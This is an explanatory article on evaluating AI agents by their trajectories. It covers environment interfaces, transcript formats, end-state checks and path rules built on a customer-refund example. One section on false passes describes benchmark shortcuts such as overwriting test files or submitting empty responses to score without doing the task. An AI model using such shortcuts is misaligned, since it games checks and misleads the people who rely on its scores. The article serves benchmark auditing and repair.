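# Trajectory evaluation of AI agents: scoring the paths agents take through simulated environments

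## Agents, simulated environments and the record of a run

Trajectory evaluation tests AI agents by examining the whole course of their work. An agent is a system that chooses actions one after another in response to what it observes. Today it is often a language model with tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's order system. A tester places the agent in a simulated environment, which is a program that holds a state, accepts actions and returns observations. The tester can reset this environment without affecting the real world. The tester records what the agent observed and did, and an evaluator, which may be a program, a person or another model, then turns the record into a verdict or a score.

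Developers of language-model agents took their interface and much of their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. Researchers in that field had trained and tested programs on Atari games, Go and simulated robots. Use of language-model agents is growing fast. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) reports that the amount of text agents consumed on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, grew roughly fourteenfold between February and August 2026, to nearly five times the amount consumed through people's direct use.

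An agent is harder to mark than a chatbot's single answer, because the agent may look things up, change files, spend money and write to people before it stops, and two agents may reach the same end state by very different routes. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from reset to stop (many papers write "episode" or "rollout"). The trajectory is the ordered sequence of observations and actions in the run, along with any recorded rewards and stated reasoning. The transcript is the stored, readable record of the trajectory, and it may leave things out.

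### A refund in six steps

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that the kettle from order 1042 does not work and asks for a refund. A support agent handles the request in six actions.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify the customer (email, postcode) | Identity confirmed |
| 2 | Look up order 1042 | Kettle, $40, paid by card, delivered 12 days ago |
| 3 | Read the rules on refunds | Verify the customer before any refund; refund only within 30 days of delivery, to the original card |
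| 4 | Check eligibility of order 1042 | Eligible, day 12 of 30 |
| 5 | Refund $40 to the card | Refund issued |
| 6 | Reply to the customer | Message delivered; the run ends |

The customer's opening message comes before step 1 and is the first thing the agent observes. Only step 5 changes the shop's database. Steps 1 to 4 read from it, and step 6 sends a message. An agent that jumped straight to step 5 would therefore leave the database in the same state as one that took every step.

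The example follows the pattern of *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent can read or change the database only through its tools, a simulated user plays the customer, and written rules bind the agent. Those written rules are the procedure. (*τ-bench* uses the word "policy" for them, which in reinforcement learning means something else: the agent's way of choosing actions.)

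### Reset and step

OpenAI's library Gym, published in 2016, became the de facto standard for connecting a learning program to a simulated environment. Its maintained successor is the open-source library Gymnasium, which Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe in *Gymnasium* (2024). A Gymnasium environment has four main components. The `reset` method begins a run by putting the environment in an initial state, and the `step` method carries out one action. The observation space defines the structure of what the environment may return, and the action space defines the valid actions. For the shop, the observation space would be text and the action space would be the six tools with their arguments.

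Only `step` moves the simulation forward. If the support agent deliberates for ten minutes between steps 3 and 4, no time passes for the simulated customer unless the designer has built the passage of time into the environment.

Each call to `step` returns five values:

- `observation`, what the agent gets to see next
- `reward`, a number that scores the move just made
- `terminated`, true if the run has reached a natural end
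- `truncated`, true if something outside the task has cut the run short
- `info`, a dictionary of extra details, mostly for debugging

The `reset` method returns only an observation and an `info` dictionary. It accepts a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. The *Gym Migration Guide* from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, gives reproducible runs as the reason `reset` takes a seed. The seed fixes the chance events inside the environment but not the randomness in how a language model picks its words, so two runs of the refund task from the same seed can still diverge at the first action.

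### The same loop in mathematical notation

The interface corresponds closely to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Partially observable" means that the agent receives observations but never the full state. "Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. A POMDP is a list of seven objects, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, μ).

| Symbol | Meaning | In Gymnasium | In the refund example |
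|---|---|---|---|
| S | the set of possible states | held inside the environment | the database, plus what the customer wants and has revealed so far |
| A | the set of actions | action space | tool calls and replies |
| T(s, a) | the probabilities of each next state after action a in state s | part of `step` | how a refund alters the order |
| R(s, a, s′) | the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a | part of `step` | for instance 1 at the end of a correct run, otherwise 0 |
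| Ω | the set of possible observations | observation space | tool results and customer messages |
| O(s) | the probabilities of each observation in state s | part of `reset` and `step` | what the shop's system shows the agent |
| μ | the probabilities of each starting state | part of `reset` | which customer, order and complaint come up |

`reset` draws a starting state s₀ from μ and returns an observation o₀ drawn from O(s₀). When the agent takes action aₜ, `step` draws the next state sₜ₊₁ from T(sₜ, aₜ) and returns an observation oₜ₊₁ drawn from O(sₜ₊₁), together with the reward rₜ₊₁ = R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The agent chooses each action using its policy, which assigns a probability to every possible action given what the agent has observed so far.

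In customer service, what the agent sees depends on the tool it has just used as well as on the state, so *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a study of *τ-bench*, has the transition function return the next state and the observation together. In this description, the database tools are deterministic, so the same call in the same state always gives the same result. The same reply to the customer can lead to different results, because a simulated user makes up the next message and may reveal a little more of what it wants.

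With this notation the trajectory of a run of n actions is

h = (o₀, a₀, r₁, o₁, a₁, r₂, o₂, …, aₙ₋₁, rₙ, oₙ)

It holds one more observation than it has actions, since the agent sees something before it first acts. The refund has six actions and seven observations. The return of the run is the sum of its rewards:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Learning algorithms often discount later rewards, multiplying them by γ, a number slightly below 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the hundredth step counts for about 0.37. The plain sum of rewards is better for scoring finished runs, since a correct refund is just as correct if it took longer.

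In many environments for language-model agents, almost all the rewards are zero. *VisGym* (2026), a collection of environments for agents that work with images as well as text, gives a reward of zero until the agent takes an action that ends the run, then computes a score from the state. Under this scheme, a run that correctly issues a refund has the rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and a return of 1. A run that skipped verification could have the same return if the final reward does not depend on that step.

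### Termination and truncation

Older versions of Gym marked the end of a run with a single flag, `done`. Gymnasium uses separate flags for termination and truncation. A run terminates when it reaches a state that ends the task, because the agent has either reached the goal or failed in a way that leaves nothing more to do. A run is truncated when something outside the task stops it, most often a limit on the number of steps.

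Towers and colleagues explain the difference between termination and truncation with a race of n laps that a car has to finish as quickly as possible. If crossing the line after the last lap terminates the run, the driver should optimise for exactly n laps. Going so fast that the car would crash just past the line does no harm, because the run ends before the crash. If the end of the last lap only truncates the run, the driver has reason to behave as though the race went on, and will drive more safely towards the end and collect somewhat less reward within the n laps.

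The distinction matters first of all for learning. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state, the reward still to come from it, and update the estimate after each step with a target of the form

target = reward + (1 − terminated) × γ × estimated value of the next state

The last term drops out after a terminal state, when no more reward is possible, but it must stay after a truncation because the agent could have collected more. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this correction in a small grid world with two goals. Once the learner stopped treating time limits as terminal states, it found the best policy for a task with no time limit, which is always to head for the more rewarding goal. Much published code failed to make this distinction. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for a tutorial on DQN, a standard learning algorithm, and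 found that only one handled both cases correctly.

A related problem in scoring is that a run cut short can receive the same return as a run that failed. Suppose the refund agent has a limit of four steps. It verifies the customer, finds the order, reads the rules and confirms that the order is eligible, and then the environment stops it. A second agent misreads the 30-day rule, tells the customer no and closes the conversation, also at its fourth step. Neither has issued the refund, but only the second agent made a mistake. The first agent's record shows only that it did not finish within four steps. Under a scheme like that of *VisGym*, both runs have a return of zero, but the first ends with `truncated` true and `terminated` false, and the second with the reverse.

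A tester who counts both runs as failures is measuring success within four steps. This is reasonable if the limit is reported next to the score, but misleading if readers take the score as a measure of whether the agent can handle refunds at all. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as when a shop promises an answer within a fixed number of exchanges. The Farama Foundation treats the end of such a run as a termination and says the agent must then be able to observe how much time remains, which it needs in order to plan for the limit.

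A language model can also be cut off while choosing an action, if its response reaches the limit on tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the response then comes back with the status "incomplete", and this can happen before the model has produced any visible text. The environment cannot detect this, so the program that connects the model to the environment has to record it.

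### Language-model agents in the same loop

A language model reads and writes text, so connecting code has to turn observations into text and the model's output into valid actions. The loop itself stays the same. *GEM* (2025), a library of environments for language-model agents, keeps `reset`, `step` and the five return values almost unchanged.

BrowserGym does the same for the web. In *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024) put several existing collections of web tasks behind the Gymnasium interface, so that one agent can attempt all of them without new code for each. The environment consists of a chat window and a real browser. An observation contains the goal or the chat so far, the list of open tabs, a screenshot, and any error message from the last action. It also contains two structured descriptions of the current page: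 its document object model (the nested set of elements that make up the page) and its accessibility tree (the kind of description that screen readers use). In one example, an agent tries to click a search button hidden behind a drop-down menu. The click fails, but the run continues and the next observation includes the error, so the agent has a chance to correct itself.

BrowserGym lets each agent's developer decide how much of this material reaches the model. One agent may work from the screenshot and another from a filtered accessibility tree, so what the environment returned and what the model read can differ within a single step. Actions also vary. An agent can upvote a forum post by clicking the button using its identifier, selecting the button and pressing Enter, clicking at its screen coordinates, or running a line of Python. All four have the same effect on the page but leave records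 that look quite different, which makes paths harder to compare.

The meaning of "step" varies between systems and papers, so a figure such as "12 steps on average" means little without a definition. In Gymnasium, a step is one action. In *CUA-Lite* (2026), a platform for agents that operate computers and phones, actions are tool calls and observations are tool results, but a single call may contain a sequence of clicks and keystrokes. Zheng and Yang use "step" for one request to the model and any execution that follows from it, "turn" for all the steps between a user's message and the agent's answer, and "session" for a series of turns.

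### What a transcript stores

Two file formats show what people keep from a run. Minari, from the Farama Foundation, is for reinforcement learning and closely follows the notation above. Under the Farama Foundation's *Dataset Standards*, each stored run holds its observations (including the initial one), actions, rewards, and termination and truncation flags for every step, and its metadata include the undiscounted return. A small program wrapped around the environment collects these values. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* shows that the program can also collect the `info` dictionaries if that setting is on, and that a user can later rebuild the original environment from the dataset. The user can then re-examine a run if its stored values leave a question open.

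The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) records runs of language-model agents. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* documents it and lists converters for several widely used coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A file names the agent, its version and usually the model, then lists numbered steps. Step 5 of the refund would hold the agent's message, the refund tool's name and arguments (order 1042, $40, card), the result "Refund issued", the token counts and cost, and optionally the agent's reasoning. The customer's opening message is also a step in ATIF, so the six-step refund becomes seven steps.

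Harbor also supplies a validator, which checks that steps are in sequence, timestamps are correctly formatted and tool results refer to existing calls. It checks only the form of the file, so a transcript can pass with half the run missing.

The Go programming language project (2026) publishes code for a later version of ATIF that has no dedicated field for a reward or for how the run ended. Developers can record both in a free-form "extra" field. If they don't, a reader of the file may be unable to tell whether the agent stopped on its own or ran out of steps.

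### What a transcript leaves out

The largest omission is the state of the environment. Neither format has a standard field for it, and a transcript normally holds only what the agent received. For example, a transcript may include a tool's message "Refund issued" without showing whether the database now has one $40 refund or two. To check the end state (the state of the environment when the run stops), an evaluator has to query the database or save a copy of it before the next reset.

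A sample file in the same Go project shows how little a transcript can reveal. The task is to create hello.txt. The agent first makes a test directory and then writes two other files into it. Each time, the terminal displays only the command, so the transcript contains no direct evidence of what is on the disk. After the fourth step, a system message notes a "context summarization and handoff". The work of three sub-agents (helper agents that the main one starts) appears only as references to three other files, and the run continues in yet another. Anyone who read only the main file would conclude that the agent never created hello.txt.

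Such summaries are common in long runs because models can take in only so much text at once. The connecting code therefore replaces earlier messages with a shorter version. Zheng and Yang point out that an agent may then break a rule because the summary leaves it out. If the 30-day limit disappeared in this way between steps 3 and 5, the agent would look careless in a complete transcript, and only a record of the model's input at step 5 would explain the mistake.

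The agent's reasoning is often missing as well. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page in its developer documentation, states that no setting returns the model's raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but the company's current models return an empty field by default. OpenAI also hides reasoning tokens from developers and provides summaries only on request. A sample response in its guide used 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, so about 86 per cent of what the model generated would be missing from the transcript. Any "stated reasoning" in a transcript from these models is therefore either a summary or remarks that the agent wrote for others to see.

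These gaps are typical. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, found that logging systems commonly keep the inputs and outputs of each operation. Fewer keep the reasoning behind an action or the permissions that governed it, and exchanges between agents are recorded less consistently. The refund transcript also lacks permissions, since it records the $40 payment but not whether the agent had authority to make it. Some methods try to recover missing information afterwards. Watson, which the review discusses, reconstructs plausible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, but the result is a guess rather than part of the record. Other methods, such as AgentSight, record network traffic and operating system activity from outside the agent's own software. They capture effects that the agent's framework never logged, but then have to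 work out which action caused which effect.

An incomplete record can also change a verdict, even when the logging and grading code has no bugs. *AgentEval* (2026) tested this by deleting required fields from the evaluator's copy of the data while leaving the original runs unchanged. An evaluator that first checked whether its evidence was complete returned 192 assessments as unresolved. A plain checker, which has no "unresolved" category, treats a missing field as a condition the agent failed to meet, so it fails the agent for a gap the agent did not cause.

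## Success judged by the end state

An outcome check, the simplest kind of evaluator, grades only the end state or the agent's final answer as pass or fail. For the kettle refund, it could be a short program that checks in the shop's database whether order 1042 has exactly one $40 refund to the original card.

Papers often call a pass "success", but they also use the word for a high return and for a run that ends in a goal state. A run can count as a success under one of these definitions but not another.

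### Return, goal state and success

In Gymnasium's Lunar Lander environment, an agent fires a small spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. The agent earns points for approaching the pad and slowing down, and loses a few each time it fires an engine. It also earns 100 points for coming to rest or loses 100 for crashing. A run counts as a solution if its total score is at least 200.

Suppose two agents make ten runs each.

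| | Returns | Mean return | Runs at 200 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 210 in all ten | 210 | 10 |
| Agent B | 290 in eight, −50 in two | 222 | 8 |

A tester who ranks the agents by mean return picks B, which uses less fuel when it lands but fails a fifth of the time, while one who counts runs above the threshold picks A. However, the threshold treats returns of 201 and 290 as equal.

The `terminated` value is true after both a crash and a landing, so it doesn't show which one happened. The lander can also come to rest outside the flags that mark the pad and still collect its 100 points. To find out whether it landed on the pad, the tester needs an outcome check, a program that compares the lander's final position with the position of the flags.

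Designers of environments for language-model agents often avoid the disagreement by making the check's verdict the only reward.

### Comparing databases

*τ-bench* works this way. Its reward is a product of two numbers, each 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

One score is 1 if the final database is identical to a target database. A second score is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain all the required information.

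In one retail task, the simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The person who wrote the task has annotated it with a single database change (return the bottle, refund to a particular credit card) and two strings, "54.04" and "41.64". Scoring a run then takes five steps:

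1. The agent and the customer talk, starting from a fixed database, until the customer ends the conversation.
2. The evaluator applies the annotated change to a fresh copy of the starting database. This gives the target.
3. It compares the target with the database the agent left behind.
4. It searches the agent's messages for the two strings.
5. It multiplies the two results.

Looking up a record doesn't change the database, so the agent can look up records in any order and any number of times without affecting its score. Asking the customer to confirm doesn't change the database either, so an agent that issues the return without asking still passes, even though it breaks the procedure.

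Comparing the end state with a single target works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the instructions to the simulated customer don't mention a payment method, the customer may name different cards in different runs, and then even a faultless agent will leave the database in different states. *τ-bench* removed such ambiguities by hand, by repeatedly running an agent on draft instructions, reading the trajectories and tightening the wording. It also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no passes.

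In τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench, the simulated customer also has tools and can change the shared world, for instance by switching a setting on their own phone. The end state therefore includes the customer's device as well as the company's records, and the benchmark can check directly whether the phone has a working connection again.

### Checking web pages and answers

*WebArena* (2023) introduced 812 tasks on working copies of websites, with programs to check the outcomes. An agent built on GPT-4 completed 14.41 per cent of them at the time, compared with 78.24 per cent for people. Some tasks involve finding information and others involve changing a site, so WebArena needs several kinds of rule. *WebChoreArena* (2025) describes these rules and uses them for its own set of tasks. The examples here apply the rules to the kettle shop, where the agent has to find out how long ago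 order 1042 arrived (reference answer "12 days") or refund it.

| Rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `exact_match` | The answer is identical to the reference | "12 days" passes, "It arrived 12 days ago" fails |
| `must_include` | The reference appears somewhere in the answer | "It arrived 12 days ago" passes, and so does "112 days" |
| `fuzzy_match` | A language model finds the answer equivalent | "Just under two weeks" may pass |
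| `url_match` | The browser ends at the expected address | The page for order 1042 is open |
| `program_html` | Chosen elements of a page hold the expected values | The order's status reads "Refunded" |

For tasks that change data, a page that looks right is weak evidence that the agent succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that WebArena also checks the site's backend to confirm that an order exists, not just that a confirmation page appeared.

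### Running unit tests

The end state of a coding task is a changed set of files, which evaluators usually check by running the code. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives an agent a reported problem from a popular Python project. According to Anthropic, the agent's solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking existing ones. The evaluator therefore needs "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail before the repair and must pass after it, and "pass-to-pass" tests, which must pass both before and after.

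Suppose the kettle shop's software wrongly approves refunds on day 31. A fail-to-pass test calls the eligibility function with 31 and passes if the function refuses the refund. A pass-to-pass test calls it with 12 and passes if the function approves. A patch that refuses every refund fails the second test, so the evaluator correctly rejects it. But a patch that refuses refunds only on day 31 passes both tests, even though the shop would still pay out on day 32. Unit tests check a program's behaviour on only a few inputs, so their reliability depends on which inputs are chosen.

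### The case for ignoring the route

According to Anthropic, outcome checks written as programs are fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug. Most of the work goes into writing the task, and scoring each further run takes almost no additional work.

End-state checks also accept routes that nobody planned. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. A tester might require four tool calls in a fixed order: get the booking, get the customer's profile, modify the booking, update the support ticket. An agent that read the ticket first, skipped the unnecessary profile call or retried a lookup after a temporary error would fail this test even if it had recorded the guest's request correctly. A check of the final booking and ticket would pass the agent in all three cases.

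The opposite case is more worrying. The agent tells the guest that it has added the request, and the transcript reads well, but the field in the booking is still empty.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured how often runs look finished when they are not. Its simulated environment, ThinkingBox, has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent must follow procedures of 945 to 3,684 words, and the simulated user supplies missing details only when the agent asks. Each model attempted every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate, at 66.5 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra passed 58.3 per cent.

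The verdict on a run is a product of m checks, so a single failed check fails the run:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

The main check computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the final database and compares it with the hash of the expected one. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks a required property of the reply, such as whether it warns the guest that a quiet room depends on availability. The other 477 tasks check only the database, so an agent that makes the right change and then misreports it to the user can still pass.

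Li and colleagues reanalyzed 121,680 runs by 12 models, 79,853 of which had failed, to see what the database comparison adds. They applied three tests to the failed runs, each stricter than the one before but all weaker than the database comparison.

| Weaker test | Share of failed runs that pass it |
|---|---|
| The agent ends with a message that declares the work done and asks no question | 84.86% |
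| It has also made at least one tool call that changes the state | 80.88% |
| The last tool response also contains no explicit error | 67.24% |

These are shares of the failed runs, so they don't directly give the chance that a run which passes a weaker test is bad. The totals do set a minimum for the third test. It accepted 53,697 bad runs and at most 41,827 good ones, so at least 56 per cent of the runs it accepted were bad. Li and colleagues deliberately chose weak tests, and checking the arguments of each call as well would catch more bad runs. But agents in this study often called the right kind of tool with the wrong arguments. Of the failed runs, 78 per cent left a wrong value in some field, 43 per cent made an unwanted change and 25 per cent omitted a required one (a run can do all three).

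Comparing the whole database catches unwanted changes. If the check covered only a $40 refund on order 1042, an agent would pass even if it issued the refund twice or accidentally changed another customer's address.

The same verdict can serve as a training reward. Li and colleagues used it to train the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, which then passed 60.8 per cent of its runs, up from 51.7 per cent.

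Versions of ThinkingBox differ in how they score runs broken by system errors. Li and colleagues count these runs as failures of the agent. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* documents an adapter with `reset` and `step` that reports infrastructure failures separately, so a crashed server doesn't lower a model's score.

### False passes

An outcome check accepts some end states and rejects the rest. It gives a false pass when a bad run ends in an accepted state, and a false fail when a good run ends in a rejected one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used agent benchmarks. They found seven in which the verdict might not match the outcome, and seven in which flaws in the tasks offered shortcuts or made success impossible.

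An agent can pass some end-state checks by doing nothing. In *τ-bench*, 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to change a ticket that the rules don't allow them to change, and the agent should refuse. The correct end state for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns only empty responses passes them. That agent scored 38 per cent on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored about 35 per cent.

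The database was in its correct state and the comparison worked as intended here, but the pass gives no evidence of ability. If the kettle's owner wrote on day 45, an agent that read the rules and politely declined would leave the same database as one that crashed on startup. Designers can fix this by requiring agents to record refusals in the database. Tasks in ThinkingBox often require the agent to resolve a support ticket in a particular way, and reviewers confirmed for each task that its checks reject an agent that does nothing. A simpler precaution is to run a do-nothing agent and publish its score next to the others.

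The audit turned up other false passes, some of which led to large overestimates.

| Benchmark | What the check let through | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Answers padded with irrelevant material, and empty replies to questions that have no answer | 1.4–5.2% |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | Programs tested with varied numbers but never with other array shapes or memory layouts | 31% |
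| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | Attacks that put a SLEEP command in the database log, whether or not the database had executed it | 32.5% |
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Solutions graded by test files that the agent could overwrite | Up to a full score with no task solved |

The CVE-Bench case shows that an outcome check can fail to measure the outcome. The check was for an attack that works by making the database pause. The designers looked for the attack's command in a log because that was easy to do, but a logged command may never have run.

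Some incorrect patches also pass unit tests. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found incorrect patches passing on 5.2 per cent of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7 per cent in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection. They report that 24 per cent of the top 50 positions on the Verified leaderboard were incorrect as a result. Small scoring errors can change many ranks when the leading agents have similar scores.

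### False fails

False fails usually happen when a task's designer didn't foresee a good result. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's rules and used it to get the customer a better result than the annotated one, but the evaluator marked the run as a failure. A database comparison can't take into account whether an airline would want its agent to use the loophole.

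Other false fails come from incomplete instructions or outdated checks. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer use, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser had broken because live websites had changed since the designers wrote the checks. This lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

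In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), Gan, He and colleagues counted false fails by hand. They ran GPT-5.5 on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a selection from WebArena, in four settings that differed in the step limit and in whether the agent received written guidance on how to approach a task. Reviewers then re-examined every failed run. They changed a verdict only if the environment, the screenshots or the final answer supported the change, and never just because the agent claimed to have finished.

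| Setting | Passed by the evaluator | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 |
| 15 steps, with guidance | 49 | 61 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 51 | 63 |

The evaluator rejected 47 successful runs, which lowered the measured success rate by between 5.45 and 8.49 percentage points in each setting. In some runs, the agent gave a correct answer in the wrong format. In others, the rule missed a successful change to the site, or the agent reached the right result but then stopped in a way the evaluator couldn't process.

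The errors weren't evenly distributed. At 15 steps, guidance appeared to make no difference, but after review it showed a benefit of three tasks. At 25 steps, review reduced its apparent benefit from eight tasks to six. With one run per task, neither corrected difference is statistically significant, so the audit doesn't establish that guidance helps. It does show that adding the same constant to every score wouldn't correct the errors. The reviewers checked only failures, so their corrections could only raise scores. Any false passes of the kind Zhu and colleagues found in WebArena would still be in the totals.

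### Repairs

The most direct fix is to change what the end-state check covers. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the target cover every state a successful agent could reach, that the check include parts of the environment the agent should have left alone, and that the required change be too complex to produce by accident. They helped revise CVE-Bench along these lines, which removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), UTBoost exposes wrong patches that had passed SWE-bench by adding tests and repairing the program that reads the test logs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found defects in 28 tasks. AI agents ran the reference solutions, gathered evidence and proposed corrections, and the maintainers released version 2.1 with the corrections they accepted.

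In ThinkingBox, Li and colleagues avoid part of the problem by including only tasks with one correct end state. This protects agents from being failed for a valid resolution, but the scores don't cover cases in which a support worker has to choose between two reasonable remedies.

WebArena received a fuller revision, WebArena Verified, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes as having audited tasks and reference answers, deterministic evaluators and version-controlled data. One new evaluator checks the agent's response, and another checks the requests that the browser sent to the site. A recorded request is stronger evidence than the text of a page, but requiring one can fail agents that complete the task another way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents Baya, an agent that calls a site's programming interface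 instead of clicking through its pages. Baya can create the forum post that a task asks for, and the request evaluator will still reject the run because the browser never sent the expected request. Baya's developers therefore kept the revised tasks but went back to WebArena's older checks for those that had used page or text rules, and reported results on 581 tasks.

*Web$hell* (2026), a study of another way for agents to use the web, kept the new evaluator but covered 789 of the 812 tasks, because the Wikipedia data needed for the other 23 was impossible to download. These two studies, the original WebArena and WebArena-Lite used four different sets of tasks and more than one evaluator, so their percentages can't be combined in a single ranking.

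## Rules about the path: when a correct result was reached the wrong way

The repairs above change which end states an outcome check accepts, but they can't make the check depend on how the agent reached those states. This limit follows from two premises.

1. An outcome check depends only on the end state and the final answer, so it gives the same verdict on any two runs that share both.
2. Two runs can share an end state and a final answer even though one followed the procedure and the other broke it.

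An outcome check therefore cannot distinguish such runs. It gives both the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them if success includes following the procedure.

Suppose the kettle shop's procedure requires an eligibility check before every refund. One agent takes all six steps of the original example. Another skips the check in step 4, refunds the same $40 to the same card and sends the customer the same reply. Both runs leave the database in the same state, so both pass.

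The first premise is true by definition, so the argument depends on the second. The second premise easily holds in customer service because looking up a record or talking to the customer leaves the database unchanged, as in τ-bench.

### Storing the history in the state

A designer can get around the second premise by making the environment record more. If the eligibility tool set a field called `eligibility_checked` on the order, the two runs would end in different states, and an ordinary outcome check would detect the skipped step. In principle this works for any rule, because the environment could store the whole trajectory.

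Adding single fields to the database, however, means deciding before the run which events matter. A field for the eligibility check won't show that the agent skipped the customer's confirmation. Storing the whole history avoids that decision, but then two good runs almost never end in the same state, so comparing them with one target database, as τ-bench does, would fail nearly all of them. The evaluator would need a program that reads the stored history and decides whether the steps came in the right order, which is a path check even if the history is in the database.

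The designer can also build the rule into the tool. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) contrasts an airline tool that cancels any existing reservation, regardless of the rules, with a retail tool that returns an error and changes nothing if the order isn't eligible. A refund tool that worked like the retail one would make it impossible to skip the check. This is sensible for a real shop, but a tester would no longer learn whether the agent follows the rule when nothing forces it to.

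### Why rewarding each step is not always enough

Scoring each step instead of only the end, then adding up the scores, can also fail to rank trajectories as intended. A Markov reward, such as R(s, a, s′) in the notation above, depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some orderings of trajectories from better to worse, no Markov reward gives returns in that order. They also proved that no Markov reward can express some orderings of policies or some sets of acceptable policies.

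Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and it can be restated using the shop. The agent first checks eligibility or skips the check, then issues the refund or hands the case to a human colleague. The shop wants a check before a refund but not before a handover, because the colleague will run the check anyway and each one costs money. The check only reads data, so the state at the second decision is the same whether or not the agent ran it.

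Let c and k be the rewards for checking and skipping, and f and p the rewards for refunding and passing the case on.

| Run | Return | What the shop wants |
|---|---|---|
| Check, refund | c + f | High |
| Skip, hand over | k + p | High |
| Skip, refund | k + f | Low |
| Check, hand over | c + p | Low |

The first run can score higher than the third only if c is greater than k, and the second can score higher than the fourth only if k is greater than c. No values of c and k satisfy both conditions, and discounting doesn't help because it only rescales f and p.

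A Markov reward can handle the simple rule "check before refund" if refunds are all that matter, since a small reward for checking puts the first run above the third. It runs into difficulty when the value of a step depends on an earlier step that the state doesn't record. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of those sets had no suitable reward.

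The proof assumes a finite environment and a reward that doesn't depend on earlier steps. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that learning from them is hard. An evaluator scoring a finished run avoids this problem because it only has to read one history.

### Writing a rule that a program can check

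Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. In it, the shop's rule is

G (refund → O eligible)

G means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then", and O means "at this step or an earlier one". The event `eligible` occurs when the eligibility tool returns yes, and `refund` occurs when a refund goes through. The formula therefore requires an order to have passed the eligibility check by the time the agent refunds it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) similarly uses temporal operators to block calls while an agent is running, such as an attempt to cancel a flight before looking up the details.

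A reward machine expresses the same rule as a small diagram of states and transitions. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a finite set of states, a rule for moving between them when events occur, and a rule for the reward at each move. A labelling function translates what happens in the environment into events. In the paper's example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office, but the machine stops without a reward if the agent breaks a decoration on the way. The refund rule needs two working states and two final ones.

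| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (not checked) | `eligible` | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ (not checked) | `refund` | Rejected | 0 |
| u₁ (checked) | `refund` | Accepted | 1 |
| u₀ or u₁ | anything else | no change | 0 |

Here are two short runs made up of the same three actions.

| Step | Run A | Machine state after it | Run B | Machine state after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
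| 1 | Look up order | u₀ | Look up order | u₀ |
| 2 | Check: eligible | u₁ | Refund $40 | Rejected |
| 3 | Refund $40 | Accepted | Check: eligible | Rejected |

Run A earns 1 and satisfies the formula because the check at step 2 comes before the refund at step 3. Run B earns 0 and violates the formula at step 2. Both runs leave the same refund in the database and make the same number of tool calls.

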